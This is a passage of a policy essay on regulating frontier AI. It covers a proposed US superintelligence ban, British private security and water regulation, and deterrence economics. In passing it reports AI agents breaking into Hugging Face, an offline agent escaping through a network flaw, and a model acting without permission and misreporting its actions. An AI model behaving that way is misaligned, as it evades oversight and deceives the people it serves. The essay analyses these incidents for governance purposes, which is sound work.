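Firms would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligent system it found. People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors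 call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar have given different descriptions of the systems their bill would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published when they announced the bill on 3 September, includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because a prosecutor could plausibly argue that today's best models match people at a broad range of tasks, but would find it harder to show that they exceed people in most domains.

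The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives another list as part of the definition of superintelligence itself, including speeding up AI research and entering secured computer systems without authorisation. Some existing models may qualify, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If so, the ban would take current products off the market as well as prevent future ones.

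A ban therefore still needs officials who can measure what a model can do. But the pause would change who is harmed while the government hires them. At present, firms build and sell while a small public office tries to catch up. Under the bill, advanced development would wait for the department, so developers would have a strong reason to want it well staffed and working soon. No American law now in force creates that incentive.

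Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because Chinese developers could use the time to catch up or move ahead. The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders compared this with Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty let inspectors visit missile sites and watch factory gates. Inspectors could probably find the enormous data centres that train frontier models today, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

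Sanders and Casar have introduced the bill in both chambers, but neither has passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a ban may still lack a majority, and President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

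### Cost, power and the Atomic Energy Commission

Critics of public building say that it will cost too much and arrive too late. A government laboratory has to secure a budget, buy chips and recruit people on public salaries, and private developers may have moved on by the time it produces a model. Supporters can reply that a laboratory meant to educate regulators only needs to be close enough to the frontier for its staff to recognise the problems private engineers face. That would be cheaper than leading the field, though Apertus suggests that it would still cost far more than most governments have spent. Greer, Wismar and Figueras argue in *Strengthening health system governance* that governments should avoid policies that exceed a system's capacity to govern them, a warning that applies to ambitious laboratories as much as to elaborate licensing schemes.

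Supporters of charters and bans want some releases to take longer, so the objection to slowness here is that it delays the good a model could do. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but a pause on advanced development could still postpone some of them.

A state that controlled frontier AI would also hold a dangerous amount of power. It already has police, soldiers and tax records, and a model of its own could help it search those records or watch its critics. Even without owning a model, a government with a shutdown switch could threaten a developer that had embarrassed it. Defenders of state control answer that a handful of executives now make decisions of similar importance without having to face voters. This is a good reason to constrain the executives, but the officials who took over from them could misuse the same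 power.

Courts and independent commissioners would help, provided a president could not dismiss the commissioners at will. Publishing a model, as the Swiss did, also stops a government from keeping it to itself. But a government could hardly publish a system that helps people make biological weapons, so openness offers the public little protection from the most dangerous models.

The conflict of interest has the clearest historical record. When Congress allowed private nuclear reactors in 1954, it asked the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, engineers at Commission-funded laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would reliably prevent a meltdown after a pipe broke. Some of the Commission's own experts voiced these doubts at public hearings that began in 1972, and critics accused the agency of having played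 down the concerns.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Both sides of the argument over public AI can use this history. The government's own researchers found the weakness because they did nuclear research, as advocates of rowing would expect. But their agency wanted reactors built, so it had a reason to treat their doubts as a nuisance.

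The usual reply is to copy the 1974 nuclear reform, with one body to build public AI and another to regulate all AI, public and private. The regulator could hire engineers from the public laboratory and commission tests there, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has commissioned research from the national laboratories. It would gain the knowledge that comes from building AI without having a product of its own to defend.

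Separating regulation from promotion did not work immediately in the nuclear case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and brought their habits as well as their expertise.

Separating regulation from ownership would be harder still under Sanders's fund. Even if the commissioners and the safety regulators were kept apart, the same president and Congress would oversee both, and would have to explain any fall in payments to voters. A research laboratory that sells nothing would put much less pressure on its regulator, because voters' annual payments would not depend on when it released a model. Its managers would still want larger budgets and successful models.

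## What private policing and privatised water show

The four positions disagree about whether states have managed to steer private firms in other fields, whether firms profit by complying, whether officials can see enough of what firms do, and whether the firms have grown too strong to govern. Two British industries offer decades of evidence on the first question. Private policing grew up alongside the public police without anyone planning it, whereas the government deliberately privatised English water in 1989 and set up a regulator for it.

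### More guards than police

*Questioning Anglocentrism in plural policing studies* (Leloup and White, 2023) cites figures from the security industry's European trade body showing that the United Kingdom had 364,753 private security officers and 162,324 police officers in 2013. In the United States, a 1990 study for the Justice Department estimated that private security employed about 1.5 million people, two and a half times as many as public law enforcement.

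Such counts exaggerate the change a little, since a night watchman in an empty warehouse counts for as much as a detective. But guards have also moved into places the public uses every day. Lister and Jones (2016) observe in *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability* that many people now live, work and shop in places where they are more likely to meet a guard than a police officer.

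### One node among several, or the anchor

Clifford Shearing, who worked with Bayley on auspices and providers, helped develop a theory of this change called nodal governance. In 2005 he, Scott Burris and Peter Drahos defined a node as a place where people combine a way of thinking about a problem, methods for influencing it, resources, and an organisation that can put them to use. A police force is a node, and so are the management of a shopping centre and the insurer that makes the centre install cameras. On this view the state is one centre of control among several, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it dominates the others.

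Shearing also concluded that if rich people can organise their own security, poor people should have the means to do so too. In Zwelethemba, a township in South Africa's Western Cape, he helped set up peace committees in which residents settled disputes themselves, and each case they handled earned money for local projects.

Ian Loader and Neil Walker objected to treating the state as just another node. In their position, which they call anchored pluralism, they accept that many bodies will provide security but hold that the state must remain the anchor, deciding who gets how much protection and setting the rules for everyone else. *The 'three pillars model of regulation'*, by Stiernstedt, Button and colleagues, summarises their objections to leaving security to the market. Competition may produce cheap services that make people less safe. Protection goes to those who can pay for it, who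 are often in the least danger. And people who buy their own security have less reason to support equal protection for everybody.

In *Civilizing Security* (2007), Loader and Walker took seriously the charge that the state is an "idiot" that lacks the local knowledge to deliver the safety it promises. They still concluded that no other body could anchor the provision of security.

Nodal governance describes frontier AI quite well, because developers, cloud companies, investors and several governments all do some of the steering. Anchored pluralism would require the state to decide how much risk from AI the public should bear. No government yet meets that standard, and developers mostly make the decision in their safety frameworks.

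In 2004 the legal scholar Colin Scott used the name "post-regulatory state" for a broader version of Shearing's idea. Braithwaite's new regulatory state steers mainly through laws and the agencies that enforce them. Scott pointed out that contracts, competition, social norms and the design of buildings or software also control what people do, and that private bodies exercise much of this control.

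Crawford (2006), in *Networked governance and the post-regulatory state?*, tested these ideas on British policing and found that the state had not withdrawn. Governments were pursuing ambitious projects of social engineering, often by command, and the state's role as anchor was a distinctive feature of the system. In 1998, for example, Parliament created the anti-social behaviour order, which let a court forbid someone to enter a particular street or meet certain friends. Breaking the order could bring up to five years in prison.

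This is good evidence that a state does not become passive when private guards do more of the patrolling. But Crawford was writing about the control of social behaviour, such as ordering a teenager to stay out of a shopping centre. A government's power to do that does not show that it can also direct the company guarding the centre.

Crawford also doubted that responsive regulation, in which regulators escalate enforcement gradually, was feasible while governments kept launching new initiatives and public behaviour was a political issue. Ministers facing angry headlines want to act at once. The abrupt US export order against Claude Fable 5 suggests that the same worry applies to AI.

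### Licensing the guard but not the firm

Britain was slow to regulate private security. Leloup and White describe unsuccessful bills in 1969, 1973 and 1977. In the 1980s Conservative ministers answered evidence of malpractice by saying that competition would deal with it.

Several scandals weakened that argument. In 1989 the Irish Republican Army bombed a Royal Marine barracks in Deal that a private company was guarding, and killed 11 marines. A newspaper reported that some guards had refused to patrol the graveyard because they thought it was haunted. In 1993 the security company Group 4 began escorting prisoners for the Home Office and lost seven of them within days. Parliament finally passed the Private Security Industry Act in 2001.

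The act created the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which answers to the Home Secretary. Anyone in a licensable job, such as a nightclub bouncer, must pass identity and criminal-record checks and complete training. The SIA can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, and it can prosecute people who work without one or companies that supply unlicensed guards.

Security companies themselves do not need a licence under the act. The SIA runs a voluntary scheme for companies that meet certain standards, but Lister and Jones report that some critics have dismissed it as ineffective self-regulation. The licensing rules also do not cover guards whom a business employs directly.

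That is a serious gap, because the company decides how many guards to send, what to pay them and who supervises them. If two guards are patrolling a site that needs six, revoking one guard's licence leaves it even shorter of guards. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 recommended in 2021 that the Home Office consider licensing companies whose work might include counter-terrorism. American laws on frontier AI have avoided this mistake by placing duties on the developer rather than its engineers.

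Much of the security industry wanted to be regulated. Leloup and White call these supporters "legitimators", because they hoped a state licence would give guards some of the respect the British public had for the police. The MP who proposed the 1973 bill sat on Group 4's board. When the BBC reported in September 2010 that the government planned to abolish the SIA to save money, the main trade and professional bodies campaigned to keep it. About three weeks later the Cabinet Office announced that the SIA would instead go through a "phased transition to a new regime", which had still not happened by May 2021.

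Businesses seldom fight to keep a regulator that makes their work difficult. The SIA required rather little of security companies. It had probably improved the industry's reputation, and companies were hoping to win contracts from police forces with shrinking budgets. An AI developer that calls for regulation may be sincere, but legislators cannot judge from its support whether the rules are strict enough.

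### When the regulator needs the industry

*The Post-Crisis Regulation of the UK Private Security Industry* (Booth, 2019) studies the Security Industry Authority (SIA) between 2008 and 2018. Until 2014 the SIA sought the power to license companies, which it thought would let it raise standards and reduce crime in the industry more efficiently. The Home Office shelved the idea that year. The SIA kept the same legal mandate, with tighter limits on its resources.

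The SIA responded by sharing or delegating some of its responsibilities to security companies and their customers, and by making more use of persuasion, education and guidance. Meanwhile, the government was cutting central police funding, by £2.42 billion in real terms over the four years to 2014/15. The SIA began arranging partnerships between companies and the police, and sponsoring specialised training for guards. In Booth's account, its purpose drifted from protecting the public from private security to using private security to protect the public.

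Parliament never voted for this change. It may have done some good, because a guard who has learned to recognise a terrorist preparing an attack is more useful to the public than one who has only passed a background check. But a regulator that needs companies' help to get results will find it harder to punish them, even if nobody is corrupt. On Booth's reading, the SIA was trying to do its job and preserve its independence with the means it had.

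The same pressures could easily affect AI regulators, which have few staff and often test models only with the developers' agreement. Testers have a reason to soften their criticism of a model if they could lose access to the next one.

### The Belgian comparison

Belgium regulated earlier and more strictly. A 1934 law against private militias required security companies to seek official authorisation, and a 1990 law introduced licences for both companies and individuals. The interior minister at the time said the 1990 law was meant to control the companies strictly and limit their growth. In 2013 Belgium still had more than twice as many police officers (39,934) as private guards (17,522).

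Leloup and White put the smaller industry down partly to Belgium's smaller economy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain had over three times as many guards per head as Belgium. Differences in demand, or in how each country counts guards, may explain some of the gap. Strict licensing of companies may also contribute, although the figures cannot prove this.

A 2018 ranking of 26 EU countries by how comprehensively they regulated private security placed Belgium first and the United Kingdom twentieth. Leloup and White warn against reading too much into such rankings, which compare statutes but leave out the politics around them. In both countries, some security companies wanted state licences to gain respectability, while others wanted to regulate themselves. After the 2008 financial crisis, both governments were short of money and looked to private guards to take over some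 police work. Terrorist bombings in Brussels in 2016 strained the Belgian police further, and a new law in 2017 simplified the rules so that companies could do more.

Belgium is therefore the best example of a state that set binding terms for private security firms as well as their workers. But the government relaxed those terms once it needed the guards. A government that comes to depend on frontier models for defence or public services may be tempted to do the same.

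### People outside the contract

An honest, well-trained and licensed guard can still treat people unfairly if that is what the client has paid for. Lister and Jones point out that a contract for guards usually deals with costs and outputs, and that people who are not paying have nowhere to object. For example, a shopping centre may be very pleased with guards who follow its instructions to move teenagers on whenever they stop to talk.

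In 2017 Ian Loader and Adam White described three ways of regulating the market for security guards. In the usual one, which they called "cleansing", regulators remove unfit sellers through licences, training standards and monitoring. If guards were making teenagers leave a shopping centre, cleansing would mean that the guards had clean records, but the teenagers would still have to leave.

The second model, "communalizing", draws on work by Shearing and others and is aimed at buyers. It gives poorer communities budgets and a say in their own protection, so residents of a housing estate near the shopping centre could pay for a patrol that suits them.

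Loader and White preferred a third model, "civilizing", in which everyone the market affects, including the shopkeepers, the guards and the teenagers, can discuss its effects on them. The public regulator would use written agreements to pass each problem to the organisations best placed to deal with it, and trade associations would turn those agreements into rules for companies.

Stiernstedt and colleagues reject much of this, partly in self-defence, since Loader and White had placed some of them in the cleansing camp. They reply that they had long supported training, codes of conduct and complaints procedures. One of them had proposed a tax on private security to pay for protection in deprived areas. They add that the public police also neglect or mistreat some groups, and that Loader and White have in mind residential patrols, a very small part of the industry's work.

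Their own framework has three "pillars": regulation to raise standards across the industry, redistribution to reduce inequality in protection, and responsibility to bring companies into line with the public interest. Two of them had earlier suggested standing committees on which unions, academics and consumer groups could notice when a regulator was failing to enforce its rules.

Their most convincing criticism is that the trade associations are unlikely to take up a complaint about one shopping centre, because they look after their members and deal mainly with national questions. Security companies also fund these associations, so it would be odd to rely on them to speak for the people those companies throw out.

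Loader and White's basic complaint about cleansing still holds, however, and it applies to most of the AI laws passed so far. Even a developer that passes every audit may impose risks on people who have never used its models, and the American state laws give those people no part in choosing the thresholds.

### A regulator built for the purpose

Braithwaite used the privatisation of English water as an example of the new regulatory state. Until 1989, public regional authorities ran the waterworks and sewage works and also policed river pollution, including their own. The government then sold the works and left the policing with public bodies, an unusually clear case of a state giving up rowing in order to steer.

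Each water company has a monopoly on the pipes in its region, so most households cannot switch to a cheaper supplier. Parliament therefore created Ofwat, an economic regulator that decides how much revenue each company may collect to cover its costs, as Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?* explains. Ofwat sets these limits in reviews every five years. The Environment Agency deals with pollution, the Drinking Water Inspectorate with tap water, and Natural England with certain protected sites.

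Water privatisation has had uneven results. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) finds that bathing water has improved since privatisation and that drinking water is one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well. But the companies rely too much on sewage overflows, cause too many pollution incidents and interrupt supplies too often. The Environment Agency gave England's nine main water companies 16 of a possible 36 stars in its annual ratings for 2025. That was their lowest total since the ratings began in 2011, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*.

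The same privately owned companies are responsible for both tap water and sewage, so private ownership alone cannot explain their failure with sewage. Tap water probably does better because inspectors can test it against numerical limits, and because unsafe water would make the company's own customers ill. Sewage in a river harms whoever is downstream, and someone has to detect it first. The AI dangers that legislators worry about most are more like sewage than tap water.

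### What went wrong with water

Water companies supplied much of the evidence about their own performance. In a briefing quoted by Water Briefing (2026), the government blamed a system that relied too heavily on companies "marking their own homework". Under operator self-monitoring, which the government now intends to end, companies collect data on their own discharges. The regulator had also let its engineering expertise dwindle. The plans for its successor include a chief engineer, the first in two decades, according to The Independent's *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled* (2026).

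The rules also had gaps. The EFRA Committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* notes that the industry complied with regulations for years while failing to reduce wastewater pollution. Frequent small spills could go unpunished even when their combined effect was serious. Because four regulators shared the work, a company that did badly with one could point to a good score from another.

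Developers could find similar gaps in laws such as California's SB 53, which let them set their own thresholds.

Water companies have found new ways around tougher rules on executive pay. In 2025 the government gained the power to block bonuses for the bosses of failing water companies. Defra's *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* says that the ban has stopped more than £10 million of bonuses, but that some executives' total pay still rose in 2025–26. Companies had given them retention payments and large, unexplained increases in basic salary. The environment secretary ordered a review of the ban in November 2026.

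By then the government had decided to replace the regulator. In July 2025 Sir Jon Cunliffe's Independent Water Commission recommended abolishing Ofwat and combining the water work of all four regulators in a single body, and the government agreed within hours. In its white paper of January 2026 it promised a dedicated team for each company, unannounced inspections and power to impose some penalties directly, according to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*.

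Almost a year later, Ofwat is still operating. In November 2026 it provisionally approved £3.4 billion of extra spending by 13 companies, according to its *£3.4bn of funding set to unlock further improvements for water company customers*. Ministers had promised to introduce the necessary bill in 2026, but the Cabinet Office's 25 November press release, *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities*, says it is coming next year. On 2 December the Liberal Democrats complained that no bill had appeared. The parliamentary committee wants the new framework in place by 2030.

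The committee supports a single regulator only tentatively. Officials who work with one company every day will understand it better, but they may also come to see its problems as the company does. The committee therefore asks for strict recruitment rules, audits by the environment department and published decisions.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Private policing is the more encouraging case for a state that wants to steer, but privatised water is more like frontier AI in most relevant ways.

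The British state had run both policing and water, so it started with some people who knew the work, an advantage that no AI regulator has. But the history of water shows that an early advantage is worth little if nobody maintains it. A regulator that hires excellent engineers in its first year and lets them leave in its fifth will lose its expertise, as Ofwat did.

The existence of a rival public service matters more, and policing differs sharply from water and AI here because the state kept its own police. If a guard will not or cannot deal with a violent customer, the shopkeeper can call a police officer, who has more power than the guard and does not work for the same company.

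The state even competed with private security firms for customers. In 2002 Parliament created police community support officers, who have less training and fewer powers than full officers and cost less to employ. Councils, housing providers and businesses could pay the police for extra patrols by these officers instead of hiring guards. Lister and Jones put the number of these officers in England and Wales at just over 13,500. They explain that the new officers gave the police some control over the market for patrols.

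England's private water companies have no public competitor. Defra's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed* explains that the Water Act 1989 limits the state to less than 3 per cent of the shares in any major water company. Prime minister Andy Burnham promised in September 2026 to repeal those limits. Frontier AI has no public competitor either, apart from modest efforts such as Switzerland's Apertus. If an American agency withdraws a dangerous model, it has no comparably capable public model to offer the hospitals or banks that were using the withdrawn one.

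Failures in policing are usually local. The bomb at Deal killed 11 people, but one company's poor guarding could not spread overnight to every barracks in the country. Sewage spills are also local, and many rivers recover once the spills stop.

How well an AI model can be controlled depends heavily on who holds it. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone because it ran the model on computers under its control. If someone had stolen the model file, or the company had published it, no order could have brought back every copy. AI agents can also cause harm far from the developer's premises, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A regulator that learns from each failure, as British governments slowly did with private security, may therefore allow far more harm with AI while it learns.

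The choice to let private firms row may be hard to undo. Envirotec's *Water's hour of reckoning* (2025) gives an estimate of £100 billion for taking English water back into public ownership. Campaigners dispute figures of this size, arguing that shares in a failing company are worth little. But even replacing the regulator, which doesn't involve buying the pipes, will have taken several years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

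Water is also the better guide to frontier AI because both industries have few firms. Thousands of companies sell security services, so a customer can replace a bad one and the regulator can let it close. England and Wales have 11 regional water and sewerage companies, according to The Business Times' *UK PM Burnham plans law change to allow public ownership*, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Having so few firms lets an inspector get to know each one, but it makes severe punishment much harder to carry out.

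Thames Water, the largest of the 11, has 16 million customers and about £20 billion of debt. It has faced mounting fines for pollution, and in September 2026 LBC's *PM announces new law to allow public ownership of water firms* reported that the company had warned its money would last only until the end of the year. A larger fine might bankrupt it without repairing any pipes. The law provides a better option, special administration, in which a court appoints an administrator to run the company and keep the water flowing while seeking new owners or restructuring the debt. Ministers have been able to seek this throughout the crisis, but at the start of December they still had not decided whether to do so.

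No AI law yet gives officials a comparable sanction. Legislators could create one, so that an administrator could replace a developer's reckless management without cutting off everyone who relies on its models. But the administrator, like a state taking over the company, would need the developer's engineers to stay. That would be harder to ensure than at Thames Water, where engineers have fewer other places to work and the reservoirs remain if they leave.

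## Do market incentives reward escaping the standards?

A water company that puts off repairing a sewer saves money at once, and pays for the delay only if someone traces a spill to it. A frontier developer that skips a month of safety tests makes a similar bet. Economists have a simple way to work out whether the bet pays, which goes back to an article on crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. A firm that weighs only money will comply when

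*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could gain $150 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model early. The EU's rules for general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, which here would be $600 million. That is four times the gain, so the firm will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent. Under a cap of $1 million per violation, like California's, one violation leaves the firm $149 million better off even if detection is certain. Prosecutors would have to prove 150 separate violations to cancel the gain, or 51 under the rising scale of fines in New York and Illinois.

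Even the European figure is optimistic, because it assumes the maximum fine of 3 per cent. If the Commission fined the firm a third of that, detection would have to be 75 per cent likely.

### What a withdrawal order adds

An order to withdraw the model can eliminate the firm's $150 million gain, which comes from selling the model, if officials act before the firm has earned anything. On its own this is a weak deterrent, because a firm that loses only its illicit gain and $1 million will still cut corners unless detection is more than 99 per cent likely.

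But a firm whose model is off the market also loses the profit it could have earned lawfully. Call this *L*. The firm now complies when

*p* × (*L* + *F*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the model would earn $450 million with proper testing, the firm risks $451 million to gain $150 million. It will comply once detection is about 25 per cent likely, so a withdrawal order with a $1 million fine deters as well as the $600 million fine does.

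| What happens to a firm that gets caught | How likely detection must be |
|---|---|
| Pays $600 million and keeps the gain | 25% |
| Pays $1 million and keeps the gain | No probability is high enough |
| Pays $1 million and loses the gain | More than 99% |
| Pays $1 million, loses the gain and loses $450 million of lawful profit | About 25% |

The order has to come early, because a developer that has already sold the model for six months has made most of the profit and may have used the model to build its successor.

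The gain could also be much larger than $150 million. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) valued Anthropic at $900 billion. If breaking a rule made a company worth that much 1 per cent more valuable, its shareholders would gain $9 billion. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would match that gain only if the company's turnover were $300 billion. Such a fine is based on current turnover, while investors in AI are mostly paying for the earnings they expect later.

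Executives also care about things such as lawsuits, bad publicity and engineers who threaten to resign. These add to the harm a firm suffers when it is caught, sometimes by far more than the fine does. Because of them, a firm may behave well even under a weak law, so it is hard to tell from good behaviour alone whether the law is working.

### A race between two developers

The gain depends on what competitors do, although the condition above treats it as fixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

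Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each comply with a safety standard or cut corners. The figures are illustrative profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 300, 300 | 0, 450 |
| **A cuts corners** | 450, 0 | 200, 200 |

If B complies, A can raise its profit from $300 million to $450 million by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A can raise its profit from $0 to $200 million by doing the same. B faces the same choices, so both cut corners and make $200 million each, when they would have made $300 million each if both had complied. People harmed by the models also lose out, but the table doesn't include their losses.

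An expected penalty, *p* × *F*, lowers the profit of any firm that cuts corners, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine. At $150 million, a firm does no worse by complying if its rival also complies, but if the rival cuts corners, the expected penalty must reach $200 million. Compliance is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does. With a maximum fine of $600 million, reaching the higher threshold would require a one in three chance of detection instead of one in four, while a $1 million fine would not change either firm's decision.

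When the expected penalty is between $150 million and $200 million, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the penalty is $175 million and both firms comply, neither wants to stop, because a firm that cut corners on its own would make $275 million instead of $300 million. But if both are already cutting corners, the first to comply would see its profit fall from $25 million to zero, so neither wants to go first. It therefore takes a larger penalty to get firms to resume complying than to keep them complying.

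Reliable information about whether rivals are complying can partly substitute for penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Without verification, a developer willing to comply if its rivals do has to guess whether they are complying.

The model is crude because real developers compete repeatedly and can punish a rival's bad behaviour in the next round, and because there are more than two of them. If one developer is beyond the regulator's reach and always cuts corners, the others always face a rival that cuts corners (the right-hand column), and the regulator needs the higher penalty to make them comply.

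### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to follow its safety framework even if no other company did the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

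In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, describes this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious firm would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the position of the firm in the table that complies alone. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it had been forced to choose.

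The replacement commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own model until it can.

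This strategy is reasonable when expected penalties are in the middle range, but it is least binding when the race is closest, which it usually is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but this does not commit it to pausing.

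Anthropic's policy is also separate from the document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this lets a company make one submission for the law and another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since the statute defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while Anthropic's policy keeps the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. But having two documents weakens the argument that SB 53 turned developers' voluntary promises into duties, because a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document a court would enforce.

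Under its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. OpenAI also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a right to copy the worst firm, and the announcement would at least alert outsiders, but OpenAI would still judge whether it had met them. If several developers adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements in turn.

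In July 2025 Meta rejected the EU's entire voluntary Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the company would not sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal was legal, but Meta still had to comply with the Act and would have to show its compliance in some other way. The Commission could not fine anyone under the relevant rules of the Act for another year.

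One company's refusal to sign does not always lead its competitors to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. If competition were the only pressure on these companies, one large firm's refusal should have tempted the others to follow. They may have thought that the code required little beyond what they already did, or that signing would earn them gentler treatment from the Commission.

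### What the pauses cost

The record from August 2026 onwards looks better for the developers. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own framework. Anthropic also announced temporary slowdowns at the end of August.

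On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a flaw in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions, a much broader pause than August's.

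These pauses probably did hurt the companies, because two weeks matter when competitors are a few months apart, and idle computers are expensive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But nearly all the details come from the companies. Outsiders cannot see a training run stop, or tell whether engineers would have needed part of the time for repairs anyway.

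The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October and did not. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model sometimes acted without the user's permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

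Giving up a finished product is more convincing than slowing down research, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because paying customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Its decision is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that customers loved and that also helped a few of them design weapons. OpenAI was under legal pressure too, since Florida had sued it and asked for a preliminary injunction.

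On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). This latest delay did not follow an incident. It would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied by then.

Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for 11 days, rose 15.9 per cent that day. The rise is poor evidence that markets reward caution, though it does count against the idea that they always punish it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, which Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus along with a warning that safety measures could slow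 its progress relative to competitors.

Tech Trenches makes a stronger objection about verification. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to continue. The company also says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, but it has not said who will check. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The best confirmation of any of the training pauses therefore comes from securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, and not from any of the AI laws.

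Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Delaying a future model costs a company less this year than withdrawing one that customers already pay for, although it may cost more later if a rival gets ahead.

### Asking for rules

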